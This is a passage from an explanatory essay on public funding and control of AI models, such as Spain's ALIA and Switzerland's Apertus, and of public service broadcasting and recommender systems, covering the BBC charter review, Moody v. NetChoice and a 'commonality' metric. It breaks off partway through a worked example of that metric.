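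Public money does not guarantee democratic control, because a government could pay for a model and still let a contractor keep it closed and choose what it is for. In *Who Decides What Public Money Builds*, Cominassi and Bani ask separately who pays for a model, who controls it and who decides its purpose. They think Spain has answered the first question with ALIA, a set of open models in Spanish, Catalan, Valencian, Basque and Galician that the Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinates.

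Control also depends on which country's law applies. OpenAI has offered to help other governments build data centres in their own countries. Schneier on Security's *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026) argues that an American company would still answer to American law and its own shareholders, wherever its data centres were.

### The digital public goods standard

The United Nations has given the term a more specific meaning. In 2019 a UN panel called for digital public goods, and Norway, Sierra Leone, UNICEF and the Indian think tank iSPIRT set up the Digital Public Goods Alliance to identify them. The Alliance assesses software, data, content and AI systems against nine requirements. A product must have an open licence, clear ownership and good documentation, and its designers must try to prevent harm. It must also help with the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 2030 targets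 for issues such as poverty and health. The standard combines both senses of "public good" because the licence lets everyone use the product, and other requirements concern whether that use benefits society.

The Alliance began accepting AI systems under revised rules in May 2025. Mirón Torres (2025), the Alliance's chief technology officer, explains in *AI systems as digital public goods* that developers must openly license the weights, the code and all the data used to train and test the system. They must also document its limitations and say how they tested it for bias and security. Mirón Torres concedes that the data rule is demanding, but thinks it makes AI systems more accountable.

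Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect tuberculosis using 100,000 chest scans. If it publishes the weights, the code and a detailed description of the scans, the model can meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, which requires only enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. For the model to qualify as a digital public good, the hospital would also have to publish the scans, which its patients might reasonably refuse to allow. A group of experts convened by the Digital Public Goods Alliance and UNICEF had recommended letting developers in such cases publish samples or artificial data instead, or explain how to apply for access.

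Models that learn from ordinary web pages face a different obstacle, because most pages have no open licence. Few AI systems have therefore qualified as digital public goods. The rector of the United Nations University wrote in 2026 that none had, although the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPG Registry* has listed three among 243 recognised goods. By November 2026 the Alliance recognised 259 goods.

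### An assessment of the standard

In a study commissioned by the Asian Development Bank and published in June 2026, Stinckwich and colleagues, most of them at the United Nations University in Macau, examined whether the standard suits AI. They held a workshop with experts, reviewed the literature, interviewed 20 people and then surveyed 37. The participants came from richer and poorer countries and included developers, officials, academics and campaigners.

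The interviewees disagreed about whether AI needs its own definition of a digital public good. Nine wanted one, four preferred the existing definition, and seven preferred it with added criteria for AI.

They also hoped for different benefits. One academic saw the key benefit as better delivery of services connected to the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs): "The public good is not the AI. The public good is the SDGs." People in richer countries often hoped that open models would stop a few companies from privatising knowledge. Those in poorer countries talked more about saving money and reaching people whom existing products don't serve. For example, a Cambodian farmer may have no use for a chatbot that doesn't work in Khmer.

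Survey respondents gave their highest average rating, 4.70 out of 5, to free access without interference from a third party. Being free of charge scored lowest, at 4.03, but mattered more to people in countries less prepared for AI. Respondents who put more weight on strict open-source status tended to put less on public benefit. Stinckwich and colleagues take this to suggest that maximum openness can conflict with safe and beneficial results. The evidence is weak, since 37 respondents are too few to establish such a pattern, and someone can care more about one aim than another without thinking the two conflict.

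The study recommends describing a model's degree of openness instead of giving it a pass or fail, using the Model Openness Framework. The framework lists 17 components of a model, from weights to test data, and sorts models into three classes by how many of these components their developers release. The study also recommends creating a way to share sensitive data under supervision, so that a hospital, for example, could let approved researchers study its scans without publishing them.

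Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026), in *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs*, replied for the Alliance that openness should remain a threshold. They admit that the rule excludes some useful systems, but fear that a weaker rule would gradually undermine the whole idea. They would rather develop better ways to govern data first, and are reviewing the open data rule. Each position makes sense for a different purpose. A ministry choosing software benefits from a label with a fixed meaning, while the hospital needs a way to show that it has shared everything it safely can. The Alliance could meet both needs by giving the hospital's model a different label.

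### Apertus and the Inference Utility

Switzerland has gone further than most countries in building a public model. On 2 September 2025 its two federal institutes of technology, in Zurich and Lausanne, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released a language model called Apertus. Swiss taxpayers paid for most of it by funding these institutions, whose researchers trained the model on a public supercomputer called Alps.

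The developers published the weights under a licence that permits commercial use. They also released their training code, versions of the model from different stages of training and the scripts they used to prepare the data. A researcher who finds a strange answer can therefore look for its source in the training data, which outsiders cannot do with most commercial models.

The same day, the non-profit Public AI launched the Inference Utility, a website where people can use the state-funded Apertus and other public models without running the software themselves. "Inference" means running a trained model to produce answers. The Utility runs on machines supplied by both public and private partners, including public centres in Australia and Germany and companies such as Amazon Web Services and Intel.

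Public AI called Apertus the most powerful open-source language model released by any public institution. That comparison excluded commercial models, and the developers mostly tested Apertus against other downloadable models. They reported that the larger of its two versions was close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests. Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, can work with texts four times as long as its predecessor could. It can also interpret images, an ability OpenAI's ChatGPT gained almost three years earlier, in 2023.

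Public AI's homepage lists the Utility's partners and releases but not how many people use it, so it is hard to know whether Apertus has avoided the irrelevance that Vincent and colleagues warned about. Even if few people visit the website, the weights could be valuable because researchers and companies can build on them elsewhere. Apertus also shows that a country of nine million people can build and document a large model with public money.

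Some people doubt that governments could go much further. Glenn Lockwood, who specialises in supercomputing, argued in response to a Vanderbilt University paper on public AI that the public sector cannot build its own version of what the whole industry has achieved. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Lockwood adds that governments cannot solve their shortage of skilled staff just by spending money. Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) propose in *Airbus for AI* that middle powers such as Canada, Germany and Japan pool their efforts, as European aircraft makers did to compete with American ones. Pooling would spread the cost, but the partners would have to agree on which languages and uses to prioritise.

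### Open models on private machines

In a 2024 article in *Nature*, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued that open models do little by themselves to weaken the largest technology companies. Developers still need huge amounts of computing power and data, and they often use software tools that those companies created. A company may gain from publishing a model, because outsiders improve it for free and rent the company's machines to run it.

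The Inference Utility partly supports this, since Amazon supplies some of its computing power. The reason is the amount of memory that large models need. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion weights, which at two bytes each fill 140 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop's memory. The smaller version has 8 billion weights and needs 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. The largest commercial companies' control of computing power therefore matters less for people who can manage with a small model. Gimpel and Mirón Torres favour small, specialised models partly because they cost less to run.

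Open weights also make it easier to change suppliers. If Amazon raised its prices, Public AI could move Apertus to another company or a public centre. A business that relies on a closed model has to accept its owner's terms or change models. The advantage of open weights depends on another supplier being available. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend a strategy for giving public-interest developers access to computing power, and one of their interviewees also wanted governments to invest in people who can adapt the models.

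### Weights that nobody can recall

Anyone who can download a model can also modify it. Several people interviewed by Stinckwich and colleagues feared that criminals would remove a model's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks or to help develop weapons. A company that runs its model on its own servers can close a suspicious account, but a developer who has published the weights cannot.

Some developers add licence terms that forbid harmful uses. These terms give a developer grounds to sue a company that breaks them, but won't stop someone who already plans to break the law. The experts whom the Alliance and UNICEF convened rejected such licences, partly because they are hard to enforce. Another interviewee suggested releasing a system in stages, starting with a research paper, then offering supervised access, and publishing the weights only once the risks are better understood. Developers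 would have to assess the risks before publishing the weights, because they cannot undo publication afterwards.

Vincent and colleagues would rely more on governing how developers build a model than on monitoring how people use it. A public laboratory could, for instance, leave detailed information about pathogens out of the training data. A public body could also keep the most capable weights private and offer access through its own website. This would lose some of the benefits of openness, but the body could still serve everyone on equal terms.

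The danger added by releasing a model depends on what people can already download. Withholding a model that is weaker than freely available ones protects almost nobody, so the safety objection to release is weak for most public models today. It would be much stronger if a project like the one Tan and colleagues propose caught up with the leading companies, because the public laboratory would then have to choose between publishing its best models and withholding them for safety.

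### The nationalisation debate of 2026

In May 2026 the economists Taimur Baig, of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, proposed nationalising parts of the AI industry. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) summarises their case before disputing it. Baig and Annett compare advanced AI to nuclear technology, which governments control because it can provide electricity or destroy cities. They also fear the political power of the few companies that build the leading models. They argue that the public deserves a share of the profits because it paid for much of the early research and produced the training data.

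Khanna replies that a government can guard uranium but not code that has already spread across the world. This is true of models that people can already download, but less convincing for the next advanced model, which may exist only on one company's servers. Khanna also divides the industry into layers and finds nationalisation most plausible for the most advanced models, though he warns that state laboratories would probably make slower progress. He prefers export controls and testing standards for chips and data centres, and competition among the thousands of companies that build applications. In the DBS podcast *Kopi Time E178*, Baig and Annett answer the objections that it is too late to nationalise AI and that doing so would harm innovation.

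In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that if investors abandon the two companies, the government should turn their research teams into national laboratories and run their computing operations like water or electricity utilities. They suspect that the companies may never make a lasting profit, because new models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, and competitors give away models that are only slightly worse. They cite Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as countries that already run public AI laboratories.

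Schneier and Sanders's reasons for expecting the companies to fail also weaken the case for a rescue. If models lose their value within months, the government would face a large bill every year without gaining a lasting asset. And if free models are nearly as good, the public would lose less when a company closed. Schneier and Sanders answer that the companies' scientists are valuable even if the companies' shares are not, and that a public laboratory could spend less by avoiding duplicate training runs. The government could perhaps keep many of those scientists by hiring them directly, but it would have to pay them the civil service salaries that Schneier and Sanders propose.

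Supporters of nationalisation also want different things from it. Baig and Annett's comparison of AI to nuclear technology implies secrecy, as does Spencer Ackerman's description of AI as a weapon of mass destruction in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). Schneier and Sanders want the most important models to be open and transparent. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the public built AI and should therefore own it, which could mean free access, a share of the profits or both. A government that bought a company to keep its weights secret would own the model on the public's behalf, but that would not make the weights any more of a public good in the economic sense.

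A cheaper option is for the government to own shares. Senator Bernie Sanders called for 50% public stakes in the big AI companies, and Newswav's *Will AI become a public utility?* (2026) reports that President Trump also favoured taking stakes. Public stakes could produce a dividend for citizens but would not by themselves make models open or cheaper to use. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, warn that companies would expect favourable policies in return, because the government would want to protect its investment. They prefer public AI and taxes on the energy AI companies use. The left-leaning think tank CEPR objects that a public fund would give more power to Trump's allies and help inflate a bubble in AI shares.

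Adam Thierer opposes government ownership and central control of AI. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he notes that every major technological revolution has produced similar demands in the name of safety, jobs or sharing wealth. But governments did take control of nuclear weapons, so this history doesn't settle whether they should own or control AI.

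Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalisation has already begun, because governments are gaining influence over AI companies through subsidies, large contracts, export controls and shareholdings. These arrangements can make a company depend on the state without giving the public its model weights, cheaper access or a share of its profits.

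## The case against public control of media and algorithms

A government that funds or regulates media gains some influence over what people see. Critics argue that the government will override people's own choices, protect the companies it regulates, restrict free speech or use its influence to stay in power. A policy can be open to one of these objections but not another. For example, a grant to a newspaper doesn't force anyone to read the paper, but politicians can threaten to withdraw the grant.

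### The Peacock committee and consumer choice

In 1985 Margaret Thatcher's government asked a committee led by the economist Alan Peacock whether the BBC should carry advertising. The committee advised against it. Powerbase's *Committee on Financing the BBC* quotes the committee's complaint that channels funded by advertising sell "audiences to advertisers" instead of selling programmes to audiences. The committee expected advertising to reduce viewers' choice as long as the BBC and ITV had little competition.

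The Peacock Committee wanted viewers to pay for what they watched. The Home Secretary, Douglas Hurd, summarised its plan for Parliament in July 1986 (Hansard, 1986). The licence fee would stay for a few years because viewers could not yet pay for individual programmes. Subscription would then replace it, and a national cable grid might eventually allow a fully competitive market. Public money would support only programmes that people needed and the market might not produce.

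Peacock defended this plan again in a 2004 lecture, published by the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs in *Public Service Broadcasting Without the BBC?*. He argued from consumer sovereignty, the principle that broadcasting policy should follow the wishes of viewers and listeners. "Guardians" of the public interest could help carry out those wishes when the market did not, but they should not impose their own. Peacock admitted that this was a value judgement that economics could not prove.

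Peacock also accepted that free riding made compulsory funding necessary for some programmes, such as current affairs. He therefore proposed a fund, paid for by a reformed licence fee, for which any broadcaster with public service duties could compete. A council would choose the winners, and representatives of viewers and listeners would hold half its seats. Booth (2020) concludes that the technology the committee anticipated has weakened the case for government support, and that the BBC should become a mutual organisation funded largely by subscription.

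### Where tastes come from

The most serious reply is that viewers' tastes depend partly on what broadcasters have offered them, a point Davies also made about demanding programmes. Murdock objects that the Peacock report assumes citizens already know what they want. A viewer who has never seen a subtitled drama is unlikely to subscribe to a channel full of them. If most viewers are like her, nobody launches the channel, and she never finds out whether she would have enjoyed those dramas. A recommender system can have the same effect if it treats each click on a comedy as evidence that she wants only comedies.

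Peacock thought tastes could change, though. He argued that companies make money by enticing people to try new things and that viewers learn from experience. Netflix, for instance, turned the Korean-language series *Squid Game* into a worldwide hit in 2021. But a company has a reason to develop a new taste only if it expects to profit from it, which leaves out some programmes that public broadcasters care about.

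If programmes shape what people like, a public broadcaster's programmes do too, so its editors cannot simply claim to know what viewers "really" want. A fairer test would be to let people try something unfamiliar and then ask whether they were glad they did. A recommender system could reserve one place on the page for such items and stop offering a genre once the viewer had tried it and said no. This is mildly paternalistic, but the viewer makes the final decision.

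Showing a user things she has already tried and rejected is harder to justify. An editor who does this must believe either that she is wrong about what is good for her or that other people would benefit if she watched. Only the first belief is paternalistic. Acting on the second is more like taxing her attention, so it requires evidence that others benefit and some democratic authority to impose the tax.

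Consumer sovereignty gives little support to today's biggest feeds either. Instagram and YouTube earn most of their money from advertisers, so the committee's complaint about selling audiences applies to them. Clicks can also be a poor guide to what people want. Many students in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment used TikTok but would have paid for everyone on campus to leave it. A supporter of Peacock's principle might therefore want a feed that users pay for, or one whose goals they can choose.

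### Paying for a service you do not use

Some defenders of the BBC reject Peacock's starting point. Fairbairn, who replied to him on the BBC's behalf in the IEA book, described public service broadcasting as "the collective decision we make as a society" to keep something available to all, as with health and education. She also warned that subscription would raise costs for those who stayed. Suppose a broadcaster costs £1 billion a year and 10 million households pay £100 each. If 2 million leave, the rest have to pay £125, and some of them will then leave too.

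The book's introduction responds that a compulsory fee is fair only if the people who would refuse to pay it receive benefits worth at least as much as the fee. It also gives two reasons to doubt that the BBC is truly accountable to the public. Nobody can withdraw their support by cancelling, and few people choose a government for the quality of its television.

This argument returned in November 2026. C21Media's *UK streaming customers reportedly face paying BBC licence fee under government plan* (2026) reported that users of Netflix, Prime Video and Disney+ might have to pay the licence fee even if they did not use the BBC. The research firm Ampere Analysis estimated that the change could raise an extra £1.6 billion a year (Priestley, 2026, *Adding streaming to the licence fee could give BBC additional £1.6 billion*). The speculation fuelled a petition with 600,000 signatures. *PM says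 BBC licence fee must be 'fair to everyone'* (Hibbs, 2026) reports that the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on 30 November that the government had not made a decision.

The BBC told Parliament that 94% of adults use its services each month, while fewer than 80% of households pay the licence fee. Many people who do not pay evidently get something from it. But the 94% includes anyone who checks one football score a month, and such a person may value the BBC at far less than the fee.

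Lord Annan raised an early objection to subscription in a Lords debate in December 1986, when he asked why anyone would pay for the BBC when they could watch channels funded by advertising for nothing (Hansard, 1986). The success of Netflix has since weakened that objection by showing that millions of people will pay for entertainment, but it does not show that they would pay for local news or a Welsh-language channel.

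### Thierer's case against utility status

Simons and Ghosh want to regulate Facebook and Google as utilities because citizens depend on them. Thierer (2012) argued in *The Perils of Classifying Social Media Platforms as Public Utilities* that utility regulation would leave users with fewer choices and worse services.

He thought social networks had none of the features of a utility. Starting a rival network takes only code, computers and servers, while a water company has to lay pipes. Most networks were already free, so a duty to serve poor customers would add little. People could also live without them. The leading networks kept changing too. In February 2007 a *Guardian* columnist asked whether MySpace would ever lose its monopoly, but Rupert Murdoch, who had bought it for $580 million in 2005, sold it for $35 million in 2011.

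Thierer also feared that utility status would create the monopoly it was supposed to control. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines from 1938. The Board stopped airlines from competing on price, and in forty years it let no new company join the sixteen major carriers. Thierer attributed such results to regulatory capture, in which regulators depend on the companies they oversee to keep a service running and gradually come to treat the companies' interests as the public's.

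Even well-meant rules can favour the largest companies. If every social network had to spend £20 million a year on audits and a complaints office, the cost would be 2p per user for a network with a billion users and £200 per user for one with 100,000. Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small companies. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, reserves its strictest duties for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

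The airline comparison is also weaker for some proposals than for others. The Board controlled fares and decided who could enter the market, whereas a rule that bans a platform from favouring its own products does neither. Thierer acknowledged that the main difficulty for a new social network is building a user base. Cheap servers do not remove this barrier, which is the one that worries people who write about network effects.

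### How his predictions turned out

Thierer called Google's new social network, Google+, a "very formidable threat" to Facebook, but Google closed it to ordinary users in 2019. He wrote that Facebook could lose its lead at any time, yet it is still one of the world's largest networks. A month after his paper appeared, Facebook agreed to buy Instagram, and it bought WhatsApp two years later. Users could not move their friends to another platform as easily as he claimed they could move their profiles.

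Thierer was right that new rivals would come from unexpected places. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg rejected the US government's claim that Facebook's owner, Meta, held a monopoly in social networking. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* quotes Boasberg's finding that TikTok and YouTube "compete fiercely" with Meta. The same article notes that two other federal judges had found that Google illegally monopolised search and advertising markets. Those rulings count against Thierer's view that fears of lock-in had come to nothing.

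The Meta ruling also supports his case less than it first appears to. According to Hogan Lovells' *Federal judge says Meta is not a monopoly*, the judge accepted that apps for keeping up with friends might have been a separate market in 2012, 2014 and 2020. If so, users may have waited most of a decade for effective competition.

In the meantime, posts from friends in Meta's feeds gave way to AI-recommended short videos from strangers. Detailed rules written in 2012 for ranking friends' posts would have covered a shrinking part of the feed. Thierer was right about how fast the technology would change, but wrong to expect the change to displace Facebook. His evidence is a good reason to avoid rules that assume a particular design, but a weaker reason to have no rules.

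### Ranking as free expression

The US Constitution limits what any regulator can do to a feed. The Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws that Florida and Texas passed in 2021 because their leaders thought platforms were silencing conservatives. The Texas law prohibited large platforms from removing or demoting a post because of its viewpoint. Texas's lawyer said that a platform could delete every post about al-Qaeda, but could not delete only the supportive ones.

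The Court did not decide whether either law was constitutional. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had considered only the main feeds of the largest platforms, although the laws might also cover services such as direct messaging. But Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, explained how the First Amendment's protection of free speech applies to those feeds.

Kagan reasoned that someone who selects and arranges other people's speech is also speaking. The Court had said so in 1974 about a newspaper that refused to print a politician's reply, and in 1995 about the organisers of a parade. Facebook and YouTube do something similar when they use their own standards to decide which posts to remove, label or demote. A state may want citizens to hear a wide range of views, but it may not force a private speaker to change its mix of speech to suit the state's "own conception of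 speech nirvana".

This is a serious obstacle to using American law to make private feeds more balanced or diverse, but it affects other public good measures much less.

| Measure | Position after *Moody* |
|---|---|
| Making a feed carry a fairer balance of views | Very probably unconstitutional where the platform applies its own standards |
| Making platforms promote public service content | Doubtful, but stronger if the purpose is to keep other media in business |
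| Using competition law against a dominant platform | Still available |
| Making platforms disclose how they rank posts | Allowed unless it places an undue burden on expression |
| Making platforms let users choose a different ranking | Not decided |
| Paying for journalism or building public platforms | Not affected |

The second row depends on a 1997 case in which the Court allowed a law that made cable companies carry local television stations. The government wanted to save local broadcasting for households without cable, regardless of what the stations aired. A prominence rule like Britain's would be harder to defend in the United States, because it favours certain news for being trustworthy.

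Under the First Amendment, a state-run social network might have to keep offensive but lawful posts that a private one such as Facebook could delete. A public broadcaster's streaming service would have more freedom, because the Supreme Court has recognised that public broadcasters exercise editorial judgement when they choose programmes.

### Are recommendations a form of advertising?

The Court expressly did not rule on feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of the platform's own. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that the Constitution might treat such feeds differently. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, by the privacy campaign group EPIC, adds that the government may be able to regulate even feeds that do apply standards, if it has a valid purpose.

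*Recommender Systems as Commercial Speech*, by West, Novelli and colleagues, distinguishes moderation, in which a platform checks posts against its rules, from curation, in which software orders posts by what each user is likely to want. The paper accepts that moderation expresses the platform's values. It argues that curation only predicts behaviour in order to make money, so courts should treat it as commercial speech, a category that includes advertising and gets weaker protection. The proposal excludes public broadcasters' recommender systems because they have a social purpose.

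West and colleagues rely partly on a 1989 case about Tupperware parties in university dormitories. The sellers also gave advice on running a household, but the Supreme Court treated the parties as commercial because their main purpose was to sell Tupperware. West and colleagues see a feed the same way, as a mixture of content and selling whose main purpose is to sell.

One difficulty is that newspapers also choose front-page stories to sell copies, and this does not turn their news into advertising. Another is that platforms combine predictions about users with judgements about content. Suppose a platform predicts that a user has a 10% chance of watching a video, then halves that score because the video comes close to breaking its rules on health misinformation. The final score of 5% reflects both the prediction and the judgement, so a court could not easily regulate one without affecting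 the other.

Even if courts accepted the idea, laws that aim at balance would still fail. The Supreme Court said Texas's reason for its law was too weak to pass even the less demanding test it applies to some speech restrictions. The idea would be more useful for rules with a different purpose, such as protecting children or limiting the use of personal data.

A government might have more freedom to regulate who owns a platform than what it recommends. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban. *Islands of Algorithmic Integrity*, an essay in the *Southern California Law Review*, reads the decision as suggesting that regulating ownership raises only weak free speech concerns, and warns that a broad reading could allow extensive state control of platforms. A president who is not allowed to tell a platform what to recommend could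 then try to influence who buys it.

### Political capture

Public funding gives politicians another kind of influence. In the United States, the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), a private non-profit that stood between the government and local stations, was supposed to limit this influence. Congress approved the CPB's funding two years in advance so that lawmakers could not punish a particular programme straight away.

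In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) to stop funding PBS and National Public Radio, which he accused of bias. In July Congress took back about $1.1 billion it had already approved for the next two years. The CPB began to close in August, and in January 2026 its board voted to dissolve it. PBS cut its budget by about a fifth. Foundations started an emergency fund for the most vulnerable stations, but its $50 million target was less than a tenth of what the CPB had received each year.

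Slovakia's government removed the leadership of the public broadcaster, RTVS, by replacing the broadcaster itself. Prime Minister Robert Fico's ministers accused RTVS of bias, and in June 2024 parliament voted to abolish it and transfer its work to a new organisation, STVR. The director general lost his job well before his term was due to end. The government would choose four of the nine members of STVR's council and parliament would choose the other five, so a governing majority could fill every seat.

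Sceptics argue that these cases show a public broadcaster is only as independent as the current government allows. The best reply is that private owners are vulnerable too. In July 2025 the American media company Paramount paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought over an interview on its news programme *60 Minutes*. Paramount needed his administration's approval for a merger at the time. Selling a broadcaster therefore changes the kind of pressure a government can apply but does not end it.

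### The BBC charter review

Britain is deciding how much protection to give the BBC. A royal charter sets out the BBC's purposes and governance, and the current one must be replaced when it expires at the end of 2027. The government opened its review in December 2025 with a consultation paper, DCMS's *Britain's Story* (2025), and promised firmer proposals in 2026.

The culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, plans to make the BBC's charter permanent. The BBC now has to justify its existence at every renewal, which its chairman, Samir Shah, calls "almost perpetual" government scrutiny, according to Eastern Eye. A permanent charter would also prevent the BBC from closing just because a government failed to act in time. The BBC concedes that it has no "innate right to exist", as Screen Daily reports, and says that any decision to close it should have a public mandate and face scrutiny in Parliament.

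A permanent charter would not protect the BBC's income, because the government would still review its funding periodically. A witness for the government told a UK Parliament committee that the licence fee had been frozen more often than not over the previous 15 years or so. A freeze attracts less attention than a cut but can have the same effect. If prices rise by 3% a year, after a five-year freeze £100 of income buys what about £86 bought at the start.

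In October 2026 a committee of MPs called for an end to political appointments to the BBC's board and for funding to remain universal, according to UK Parliament's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026). In September a Lords committee had asked the government to fund any new duties or say what the BBC should stop doing, according to the summary of its letter in UK Parliament's *Time for a "bold, confident and unapologetic" approach* (2026). The Media Reform Coalition complains in *A blueprint for permanent decline* that the government ruled out other forms of public funding at the start and that ministers would settle the charter in private. Nigel Farage's party, Reform UK, has promised to end the licence fee, according to PoliticsHome's *Public Supports Permanent BBC Charter, Poll Finds*.

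### What safeguards can do

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | How a government can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Funding set several years ahead | Punishing a broadcaster for one programme | Take the money back, as Congress did |
| Funding that rises with prices | Cutting income quietly through a freeze | Pass a law to suspend the increase |
| Appointments by an independent panel | Filling the board with allies | Abolish the organisation, as Slovakia did |
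| A permanent charter | Threatening to let the broadcaster expire | Reduce its funding or rewrite its terms |

These safeguards work mainly by forcing a government to act openly. A minister who cannot control a broadcaster by appointing a friend to its board has to pass a law abolishing it and defend that decision in parliament. This will deter a government that fears criticism, but it did not deter Congress or Fico.

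A country could go further and require a two-thirds vote in parliament to change a broadcaster's funding or governance. That would have made the cut much harder to pass in the United States, where the Senate approved it by 51 votes to 48. But it would let a minority of lawmakers preserve a broadcaster that most voters no longer wanted. In Britain, Parliament could probably repeal such a rule by an ordinary majority.

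Recommender systems need a further safeguard because interference with them is harder to see. Journalists notice when a minister sacks a director general, but may not notice when someone adjusts a public broadcaster's software to rank political investigations lower. The broadcaster could publish every significant change to its ranking, with the reason and the name of the person who approved it.

### Who may decide

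All four objections concern who may decide what serves the public. Peacock wanted viewers to decide, although his scheme also needed a government to limit the size of the fund and a council to choose which programmes deserved support. After *Moody*, American platforms make most decisions about their own feeds, and their users cannot vote them out. Independent public broadcasters leave the choice to editors, who are also hard for voters to remove.

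It may help to divide control over what people see among parliament, editors and viewers. Parliament could require a public streaming service to offer news to everyone, editors could choose the bulletin, and a football fan could decide whether to watch it or hide it. If he hid it, the editors would learn something about their bulletin and he would lose nothing. But someone has to turn "offer news to everyone" into a number that software can calculate, and that person may have more influence over what the football fan sees than the members of parliament who voted for the rule.

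## Turning public service principles into a recommendation metric

Andres Ferraro, Gustavo Ferreira, Fernando Diaz and Georgina Born have tried to turn public service principles into a metric for systems that recommend films, music and books. Their metric, commonality, rewards a system for making the same categories familiar to everyone. They want engineers to compare systems on commonality as well as accuracy, because the choice of metric affects which systems get built. The four spent a year teaching each other their subjects and working out how to express those principles in an equation.

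### What personalisation leaves out

Suppose a streaming service recommends a Senegalese film only to the 200 subscribers who already watch West African cinema. They will probably enjoy it, and everyone else gets something they enjoy too. If this goes on for years, a small group will know West African film well and most subscribers will never have seen any. A test that scores each person's list separately won't detect this, because no single recommendation was a mistake.

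Ferraro and colleagues argue that recommendations shape the taste of a whole population through a loop in which a system learns from what people watch, influences what they watch next, and then learns from that. They cite research in which this loop favoured films and music that were already popular and moved male musicians up the rankings. Another study they cite found that people whose recommended music included more female artists also played more female artists when they chose for themselves. That study does not show that the recommendations changed anyone's taste, since people who already liked female artists would probably be recommended more of them and also choose more of them.

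Most metrics for diversity and fairness, like accuracy scores, are averages across users. If half the users get films from ten countries and the other half get only American ones, the average can still be fairly high. Ferraro and colleagues object that, in such an average, variety for some users makes up for a lack of it for others.

This critique is worded more confidently than its evidence justifies. Ferraro and colleagues base their work on the assumption that personalisation has cumulative effects, but say that researchers in their field have not yet identified and studied those effects.

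### Three principles and what each contributes

Commonality combines three principles of public service media. The metric covers every user, in line with the principle of universality, and uses the principle of diversity to define what those users should encounter. Both are meant to support cultural citizenship, the third principle.

The sociologist T. H. Marshall divided the history of citizenship into civil, political and social stages. Later theorists added a cultural stage, which includes a group's right to keep its own identity. Ferraro and colleagues quote the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, who thought that the quality of life of black people and ethnic minorities depended on "the whole society knowing more about the 'black experience'". A service that recommends black British dramas only to black viewers may please them as customers, but it doesn't help the rest of society learn about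 that experience.

They also draw on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who argues that compassion between citizens depends partly on art that engages their emotions. Her argument is similar to Murdock's case for comedy and drama, and it is why the metric covers entertainment rather than news.

Ferraro and colleagues distinguish two kinds of diversity. Diversity of content means a range of genres and styles, including unusual work within a genre. Diversity of source means a range of people and places that the work comes from. They expect diversity of source to encourage, but not guarantee, diversity of content, since a female director from Lagos may make a conventional thriller.

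### Editors and value communities

Ferraro and colleagues want human editors to choose the categories that everyone should know, because software that looks for rarely recommended categories might pick, say, old staff training videos. They want those editors to answer to a "value community", a group of people who share a cultural interest, such as the fans of a musical genre, and have reached a rough and changing agreement about what is good in it.

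An editor for West African film might consult directors, critics, festival organisers and devoted viewers. Ferraro and colleagues expect and welcome disagreement among these people. The researchers worry that fixed labels for genres and identities turn into stereotypes, and a community that keeps arguing about its labels can revise them. Editors would also watch the commonality scores and adjust their choices.

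This gives an editor's choices more authority than personal taste would, but Ferraro and colleagues do not explain how a community would appoint editors, dismiss them or settle disputes. Suppose half the community wants to promote popular Nigerian comedies and the other half wants Senegalese art films. The editor's decision would affect millions of home pages, most of them belonging to people outside the community, who have no say. Peacock's proposed council at least reserved half its seats for representatives of viewers and listeners.

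### The formulas

Once an editor has chosen a category, g, the calculation has four steps. The first is recall, the share of the category that appears among the first k items on user u's list:

R(u, k, g) = items from g in the first k places ÷ all items in g

The second step allows for the fact that people stop looking at different points. The metric assumes that after each item a user goes on to the next with probability γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that stands for patience. The chance that she stops at place k is then:

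P(k) = (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹

On average she looks at 1/(1 − γ) items, which is two items if γ is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9.

The third step combines the first two into familiarity, the recall that she can expect to have reached by the time she stops:

F(u, g) = P(1)R(u, 1, g) + P(2)R(u, 2, g) + … + P(n)R(u, n, g)

Here n is the length of the list. Finally, commonality multiplies the familiarity of all m users:

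C(g) = F(1, g) × F(2, g) × … × F(m, g)

Ferraro and colleagues treat familiarity as the probability that a user knows the category, so multiplying these probabilities across users gives the probability that every user does. With thousands of users, the product is too small for a computer to handle reliably, so they compare logarithms, which put the systems in the same order.

### A worked example

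Suppose γ is 0.5, each list has three places and the category contains two films. The chances of stopping at the first, second and third places are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The calculation leaves out the remaining 0.125, which is the chance that a person would have read past the end of the list.

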